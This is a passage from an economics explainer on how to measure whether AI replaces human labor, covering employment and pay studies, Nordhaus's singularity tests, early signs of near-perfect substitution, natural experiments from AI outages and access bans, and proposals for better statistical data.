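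The results also depend on which outcome is measured. Eckhardt and Goldschlag found in the Current Population Survey that unemployment rose less among workers exposed to AI than among others. But the survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, so the comparison leaves out anyone who has never had one.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, avoid this by looking at all recent graduates. The graduates' unemployment rate did not rise significantly in the summer of 2026, either compared with earlier summers or relative to older graduates and young people without a degree. Including those who say they want a job but are not officially unemployed adds nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate did not rise significantly either. But a graduate who wanted to program and now works in a shop counts as employed,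 so AI could have changed which jobs young people get without raising their unemployment rate.

### The missing white-collar jobs

The Burning Glass Institute, a labor-market research group, and the organization RAISE US compared US white-collar employment with its 2005–2019 growth trend. In *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, published in November 2026, they estimate that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if that trend had continued. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that actual white-collar employment is about 31.9 million, compared with 33.4 million on the trend. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

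The researchers attribute the shortfall to reduced hiring rather than layoffs. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021. In other industries it hardly changed. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall.

The estimated shortfall of 1.5 million jobs is sensitive to the assumed trend. If white-collar employment would have grown 0.2 percentage points a year more slowly after 2019 even without AI, for instance because more people were retiring, the shortfall would be about 460,000 jobs, or almost a third, smaller. The posting figures are better evidence of AI's effect, since they compare industries by how much they use it. But the entry-level share of postings can also fall because firms advertise more jobs at senior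 levels.

### From employment to substitution

Even if AI caused the whole gap, we could not infer σ, the elasticity of substitution, from its size, because employment also depends on how much sales grow when AI gets cheaper. Suppose AI makes up 20% of an occupation's costs and becomes 10% cheaper. By the rule from the first section, employment changes by 2 × (η − σ) percent, where η is the price elasticity of demand. Employment would fall by 4% if σ were 2.5 and η were 0.5, but also if σ were 6 and η were 4. If σ were 2.5 and η were 4, it would grow by 3%. Exposure scores do not account for this change in demand.

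Brynjolfsson and colleagues test for substitution more directly by comparing employment changes across occupations with how people use Claude for each occupation's tasks. They use the Anthropic Economic Index, which separates delegation from collaboration. In occupations where delegation is one standard deviation more common, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 10 percentage points more. Collaboration is associated with gains of about 2 points for workers aged 41 to 49. An explanation based only on interest rates or remote work would not predict this difference.

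The result links employment to whether people delegate tasks to AI or collaborate with it. It does not show how many hours of human work AI replaced, because human work can increase with delegation and decrease with collaboration, as at the two law firms in the section on usage records.

### What pay adds

Employment in an occupation can fall because employers need fewer people or because fewer people want the work. In the first case pay should fall, or at least grow more slowly, and in the second employers would have to raise it. Researchers can therefore tell the two apart by looking at pay and employment together.

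In the ADP data, employment has adjusted so far but base pay has not. This lends little support to the idea that young people are avoiding jobs exposed to AI, since pay would then have risen. The pattern is consistent with a fall in demand for these workers if starting salaries are slow to change, as they are where a company pays all its new analysts the same. Base pay excludes bonuses and company shares, which firms can cut more easily.

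Average pay can also hide a fall in demand. Suppose a firm employs five juniors at $60,000 and five at $70,000, and doesn't replace the lower-paid five when they leave. Average junior pay rises from $65,000 to $70,000 without anyone getting a raise. Tracking the starting salary for the same job at the same firm would avoid this error.

Pay also matters because σ depends on the relative price of labor and AI. Payroll records include beginners' pay but not the price of AI for the work they do.

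### Replacing beginners, complementing experienced staff

A fall in employment confined to beginners could mean that AI substitutes for them more easily than for experienced workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can replace codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and manuals, more easily than tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice. Beginners have mostly codified knowledge. In the payroll data, employment of young workers fell in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, while employment of experienced workers grew faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge.

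Suppose a firm needs both routine work, which AI or beginners can do, and judgment, which only experienced staff can supply. Routine work makes up 40% of costs, and AI accounts for a quarter of that. The elasticity of substitution between routine work and judgment is 0.5, and η is 1. The table shows how employment changes if AI becomes 10% cheaper and pay stays the same.

| Elasticity between AI and beginners | Beginners | Experienced staff |
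|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.5% | +0.5% |
| 1 | −0.8% | +0.5% |
| 4 | −8.3% | +0.5% |

The firm sells more because its product is cheaper, and it needs more judgment to go with the extra routine work. Experienced staff gain the same in every row, no matter how easily AI replaces beginners. A single σ for all labor would average the two groups and be inaccurate for both.

But slower hiring can produce a similar pattern without substitution. Suppose an occupation has 100 beginners, 40 of whom leave or grow too old for the group each year, and 100 experienced workers, 10 of whom leave. If firms replace 90% of these workers, the number of beginners falls by 4% in a year and the number of experienced workers by 1%. The slowdown could affect exposed jobs more because many require a degree, so more of their workers start at 22 or later.

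The decline in the ADP data did come through reduced hiring. Young workers left or lost their jobs less often than before, and this drop in departures was no smaller in highly exposed occupations than in those with little exposure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that a general hiring slowdown could contribute, but find that firms cut hiring of young people in exposed jobs by more than turnover would explain, and did not do so for other groups. They find a similar divergence among 18- to 21-year-olds, for whom the difference in starting ages matters less.

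The gap may now be reaching slightly older workers, with weaker signs of it up to age 34. AI may have begun to replace people with some experience. This could also be a delayed effect of the earlier fall in hiring, because someone firms did not hire at 23 in 2023 is missing from their payrolls at 26 in 2026. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by comparing how many people in their late twenties and thirties firms hire from outside in exposed occupations and in other occupations.

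## What near-perfect substitution would look like in the data

Payroll records change only after employers have hired fewer people. If AI were becoming a near-perfect substitute for labor, with a σ so high that a small price advantage moves almost all the work to it, earlier signs would appear in experiments, company records and the prices of particular tasks, but few of those data are public. Economists have mostly looked for late effects, in economic growth and capital's share of income, and as of July 2026 they had found no decisive evidence.

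### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

The Yale economist William Nordhaus proposed a set of tests for the late effects in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He uses "singularity" for a point after which advances in computing and AI make economic growth keep accelerating. In his model, labor grows slowly while information capital, such as computers and software, improves quickly. If σ between the two is above 1, information capital takes a growing share of income, and because the economy can produce more of it, growth keeps accelerating.

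In a draft from January 2017, Nordhaus simulates this with a σ of only 1.25 and capital that improves by 10% a year. Growth accelerates sharply after about 70 years. Wages also rise rapidly, even though nearly all income ends up going to capital. The tests therefore check whether σ is above 1, which is a much weaker condition than near-perfect substitution.

The table gives the draft's results, which use data ending between 2012 and 2015, and the July 2026 ratings from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026).

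| Test | Nordhaus's result | Stanford's rating, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| σ between capital and labor is above 1 | Ambiguous, close to 1 | Not tracked, because timely estimates are hard to produce |
| Productivity growth rises | Negative, 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 and well below the 1950s | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises | Positive, up almost 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Strong evidence |
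| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Negative, the ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 | Not tracked, because the ratio could move either way |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Positive | Mild evidence in two series, strong in one |
| Official figures miss a growing amount of productivity growth | Negative | Not tracked yet, for lack of data |

Nordhaus extended the two positive trends in a straight line and concluded that growth of 20% a year was about a century or more away. This assumes that the causes of the trends stay the same, so it can't account for AI learning to do tasks that now need people.

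Consumer spending provides a separate test. If consumers readily replaced other goods with ones that were getting cheaper, the cheaper goods would take a growing share of spending. Nordhaus instead found that, across 89 categories of US consumer spending since 1929, the goods whose prices fell fastest lost a little of their share, which slowed growth by about 0.1% a year. This resembles the low across-task elasticity in weak-link models. Information technology was a partial exception, since its share of spending rose as its prices fell.

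Stanford's tracker adds other series, including interest rates and electricity generation, for a total of 12. Six showed at least mild evidence in July, up from five in May. The lab calls evidence mild if a series is higher than at least 80% of the values predicted from its earlier behavior, so two or three of the 12 would probably pass by chance. It also compares recent values with the level in 2010, so a rise that ended before ChatGPT's release can count as evidence. Capital's share of income had been rising long before then, for reasons economists still dispute.

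One of the added series measures substitution more directly. It is the share of each dollar spent on a product that ultimately goes to owners of capital instead of workers, counting the whole supply chain. A share of 100% would mean that machines could make the product, and the machines that make it, without people. The share for electronics is flat or slightly falling.

Productivity growth is easy to misread. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that US output per hour grew by roughly 2.5% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. Total factor productivity, adjusted for how hard firms used their equipment, grew by only 0.07%. That second measure also leaves out growth from extra capital, so AI investment may still have contributed to the rise in output per hour.

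### Seven signs, from earliest to latest

Near-perfect substitution would probably show up late in national figures, because labor's share of income can hold up until AI does almost every task. The table lists seven signs that could appear before full automation, ordered by a judgment of how much has to change before each becomes visible. Researchers can detect a change in an experiment as soon as a model comes out, but it appears in the national accounts only after whole industries have reorganized.

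| | Sign | Data needed | Do the data exist? | What could imitate the sign | What could hide it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person adds nothing that more AI would not | Trials of AI alone, AI with a person, and AI with a larger budget | For a few tasks, mostly without the larger budget | People using AI badly | Trials with outdated models |
| 2 | Unreviewed AI output grows across many kinds of task | Logs of who checked or changed the output, plus audits | Inside some companies | Busy staff letting errors through | Laws that require a human signature |
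| 3 | New tasks go to AI first | Records of new tasks and who did them | Hardly at all | Tasks that were never worth paying a person for | Outdated lists of tasks and job titles |
| 4 | Small changes in AI's price move large amounts of work | AI prices, AI use and human hours for the same customers | Yes, but different companies hold them | Customers switching between AI models | Long contracts and slow changes in staffing |
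| 5 | Pay for a task falls toward AI's cost | Pay for the same task over time, hours worked and AI's cost | Partly, on freelance platforms | People working faster with AI | Workers leaving for better-paid tasks |
| 6 | Human steps become a smaller part of a process's cost | Cost of each step, including work done by suppliers | Inside a few companies | Outsourcing or skipped checks | Firms adding new human steps |
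| 7 | AI's share of income rises in industries that use it | Income from AI by industry, including cloud services | Partly | Higher profits or improved AI | Subscriptions that count as running costs |

### What a person adds and what the task pays

To detect near-perfect substitution, experiments that compare AI alone with AI and a person need a third group, in which AI alone gets the same budget as the AI and person together. In the earlier contract-review example, AI alone found 90% of risky clauses for $3, and AI with a lawyer found 92% for $33. If AI alone found 93% with the full $33, using the extra money for further checks, then the lawyer improved the result, but less than more AI would have. If it still found only 90%, the lawyer would be contributing something that extra AI could not replace.

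Pay for the task provides a market test. When AI is a perfect substitute, people can't earn more for the task than AI costs. More generally, the CES rule from the first section gives

w/p = (b/a) × (A/L)^(1/σ).

If firms use ten times as much AI per hour of labor and a/b stays the same, the wage relative to AI's price rises tenfold when σ is 1, about threefold when σ is 2, and by only 26% when σ is 10. So with near-perfect substitution, pay keeps falling along with AI's price even as firms use much more AI.

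This rule is about hourly pay, but freelance platforms often record the price of a job. A translator who edits AI drafts might charge half as much per page and finish twice as many pages an hour. Hourly earnings would be unchanged, so we couldn't tell from the lower price per page whether AI could replace the translator.

### Unreviewed work and new tasks

AI output used without human review is evidence of substitution only if audits show that it is reliable. Where the law requires review, a better measure is how often reviewers change the output. For example, a court reporter who certifies 1,000 AI transcripts without making a correction contributes little beyond a signature.

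Growth in unreviewed output is stronger evidence of substitution if it occurs in many fields. Programmers can test code automatically, which makes it safer to leave unread than legal advice. Code is also the easiest case for outsiders to study. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) treats the co-authorship mark that Anthropic's agent Claude Code leaves on code changes as a record of delegated work. Researchers could combine such marks with public records of who reviewed each change.

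New tasks have historically given people work after machines took over older ones. Nordhaus describes a race between automating tasks and inventing new ones, and argues that people lose it if machines become able to automate tasks on their own. One early sign of near-perfect substitution would be companies giving AI most of their new tasks from the start. This should appear sooner in new tasks than in existing ones, since no employee already does the work.

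But AI also makes some tasks worthwhile that no firm would have paid a person to do, and doing them with AI replaces nobody. Researchers would need to know whether the firm would otherwise have hired someone to do a task at the usual wage. Goldschlag's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* quotes US Census Bureau figures showing that 10% of businesses using AI had replaced workers' tasks with it and 11% had created tasks, but the figures don't show whether people or AI do the new tasks.

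### Price changes and the remaining human steps

If σ is 10, a 10% cut in AI's price almost triples the amount of AI that firms use per hour of labor. If σ is 0.5, the same cut raises it by about 5%. A large rise in AI use per hour of labor after a price cut is the most direct sign of near-perfect substitution, but the measure has to cover the use of all AI models. If two equally good models share a market and one becomes 10% cheaper, it may take all of the other's customers without replacing any human work.

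A single price cut can also mislead if it crosses a break-even point, as in the freelance example. Several price changes at different price levels would show whether the response is consistently large.

The cost of the steps still done by people can help show whether those steps are a bottleneck or AI is replacing human work more widely. Suppose a process costs $100, and $50 of that goes to steps that AI becomes able to do at a tenth of the cost. The table shows what happens if AI later becomes able to do half of the remaining human work, and then half of what is left.

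| | Cost of human steps | Cost of AI steps | Human share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $100 | $0 | 100% |
| AI learns half of the work | $50 | $5 | 91% |
| AI learns half of the rest | $25 | $7.50 | 77% |
| AI learns half of the rest again | $12.50 | $8.75 | 59% |

If AI stopped improving after the first change but kept getting cheaper, the human share of the budget would rise from 91% toward 100%. A falling share means AI is taking over the bottleneck tasks too. The calculation has to include payments to suppliers, or a firm that outsources its human steps will look as if it has automated them.

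### Income in the industries that use AI

Bontadini and colleagues propose tracking the share of income that goes to AI capital together with the price of using that capital. If AI's usefulness relative to labor stays the same, the spending rule implies that a falling price raises the share only if σ is above 1.

The share also has to rise outside the industries that make AI, because an AI company might use its own models to replace programmers while its customers still need as many people as before. A few companies account for most investment in leading models, so they can dominate national figures. Software-producing industries are about 6% of the US nonfarm economy but contributed more than 40% of the recent acceleration in total factor productivity growth, according to Bontadini and colleagues.

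Firms that use AI may respond slowly to cheaper AI, because they also have to redesign jobs, procedures and relations with suppliers. Until they do, the AI share of their income understates the long-run response. A small share today is therefore weak evidence that σ will stay low once firms have reorganized.

### Natural experiments on access to AI

Researchers can use outages, bans and price changes to see how people work without AI, or with more expensive AI, without running an experiment. Outages are the most common of these events. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled 5,868 outages from 30 AI providers and compared their timing with activity on Ethereum, a public blockchain where automated programs look for profitable trades.

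On the day of an eight-hour AI disruption, the number of accounts releasing new trading programs fell by about a third. It was still a third below normal two days later and rebounded on the third day. Existing programs kept trading as usual, and the release of programs unrelated to trading did not change. Traders thus seem to rely on AI to write their software, but not to run it.

The delay doesn't reveal σ, because a developer who expects AI to return within hours will often wait instead of writing the code alone. An outage is also too short for firms to hire anyone. Output can also hold up because workers have learned from the AI, rather than because of high substitutability. Wu cites research on customer-support workers who had used an AI assistant for several months and kept their faster pace when it went down, probably for this reason.

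Repeated outages could be more informative. While a firm still employs the people who used to do a task, they can take it back during an outage. Once they have left, an outage should reduce output more, however high σ is. If output falls more with each successive outage, that would suggest that firms no longer keep people who could step in. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), knowledge workers kept diaries while they went without language models. This method could show which tasks people take back, postpone or drop.

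Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in April 2023 lasted longer than an outage. Kreitmeir and Raschky studied its effect on 36,000 users of the programming site GitHub, according to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues. Experienced developers were about as productive as before, with minor slowdowns in simple tasks such as debugging. Less experienced developers produced more and better work without ChatGPT. *Beyond Code* (2025) notes that the study covers only a short period. The ban also affected an early chatbot, and developers could still use other AI tools, so the study is little guide to the effects of losing today's agents.

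A more recent interruption began on June 12, 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for every customer and left its other models running, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. A script run by the software developer Willison (2026) recorded Fable 5 going offline at 9:59 p.m. Eastern time. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that Anthropic restored Fable 5 on July 1.

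No published study appears to cover this episode, but researchers could compare companies that had used Fable 5 heavily with similar companies that had used other models. If AI had been replacing people, the heavy users should have needed more staff hours or posted more freelance jobs during the 19 days. The sharp cutoff makes this comparison more reliable because customers did not choose when to stop.

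The comparison would measure the value of a better model, not of AI as a whole, because Claude Opus 4.8 remained available and could complete about half as many projects on the Remote Labor Index as Fable 5. Many customers could also have postponed work until Fable 5 returned. The episode changed what AI could do, not just its price, so it would not be enough on its own to estimate σ.

The withdrawal also interrupted a cleaner experiment, a price rise on an unchanged model. Anthropic had planned to include the new models in paid subscriptions for only two weeks and then charge an extra usage fee, according to Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026). Researchers could have measured how much work customers moved back to people, as long as they also tracked switching to cheaper models.

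Researchers could also compare companies that got a model early with similar companies that had to wait. For example, Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, though those partners were probably unusual in other ways. A price cut on an unchanged model would be more useful for estimating σ, but developers often change prices when they release a new model.

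### Proposals for better data

Estimates of the share of businesses using AI in 2025 range from 9% to 78%, according to Goldschlag's paper for the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank. The share reported by the Census Bureau rose from 10% to 17% in November 2025, when the bureau began asking about AI use in any business function instead of only in producing goods and services.

Several of the proposals would connect AI use with employment:

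- The Census Bureau would ask businesses detailed questions about AI every year and link the answers to records of their employees.
- Its quarterly employment statistics, which come from millions of unemployment insurance records, would include occupations. Washington state already requires employers to report them.
- The Bureau of Labor Statistics would ask employers how many people they hired or laid off because of AI.
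- AI companies would share lists of business customers, which statisticians could match with employment records under privacy protections.

The monthly household survey is too small to show whether young workers in occupations exposed to AI are really faring worse. Large official records would make this easier to check. Employers' own explanations are less reliable, and Goldschlag expects them to become less useful over time because a firm that has used AI for years will struggle to separate its effects from those of other changes.

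These proposals would mostly improve data on AI use and employment. To estimate σ, economists also need to know what firms spend on AI and what a given amount of AI work costs. The 2025 edition of the Census Bureau's Annual Integrated Economic Survey is due to ask about AI spending, but only the 2023 results were available in mid-2026.

Statisticians could measure the missing cost as a price per completed task. They could choose a fixed set of tasks, like the basket of goods used to measure inflation, and regularly record what it costs to complete each one to the same standard. Suppose an attempt costs $50, checking it costs $10 and 40% of attempts succeed. A completed task then costs $60 ÷ 0.4, or $150. If the price of an attempt falls to $20, checking still costs $10 and the success rate rises to 80%, a completed task costs $30 ÷ 0.8, or $37.50. The cost of a completed task has fallen by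 75%, although the price of an attempt fell by only 60%.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's indicators already combine monthly payroll data with surveys of AI use and the national series in the lab's tracker. The lab acknowledges that its exposure scores do not account for how demand responds when AI makes a product cheaper, and it plans to try other measures, including data from OpenAI's framework for job transitions.

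The economist Alex Imas has called for data on the price elasticity of demand, η, which measures how much the quantity people buy changes when the price changes. Economists can estimate η for groceries from supermarkets' sales records, but comparable records for services such as legal advice or software are scarce. Companies could help by sharing their prices and the amounts they sell. These data would improve employment forecasts, but economists would still need data on AI prices and the hours people work to find out how easily AI replaces people.
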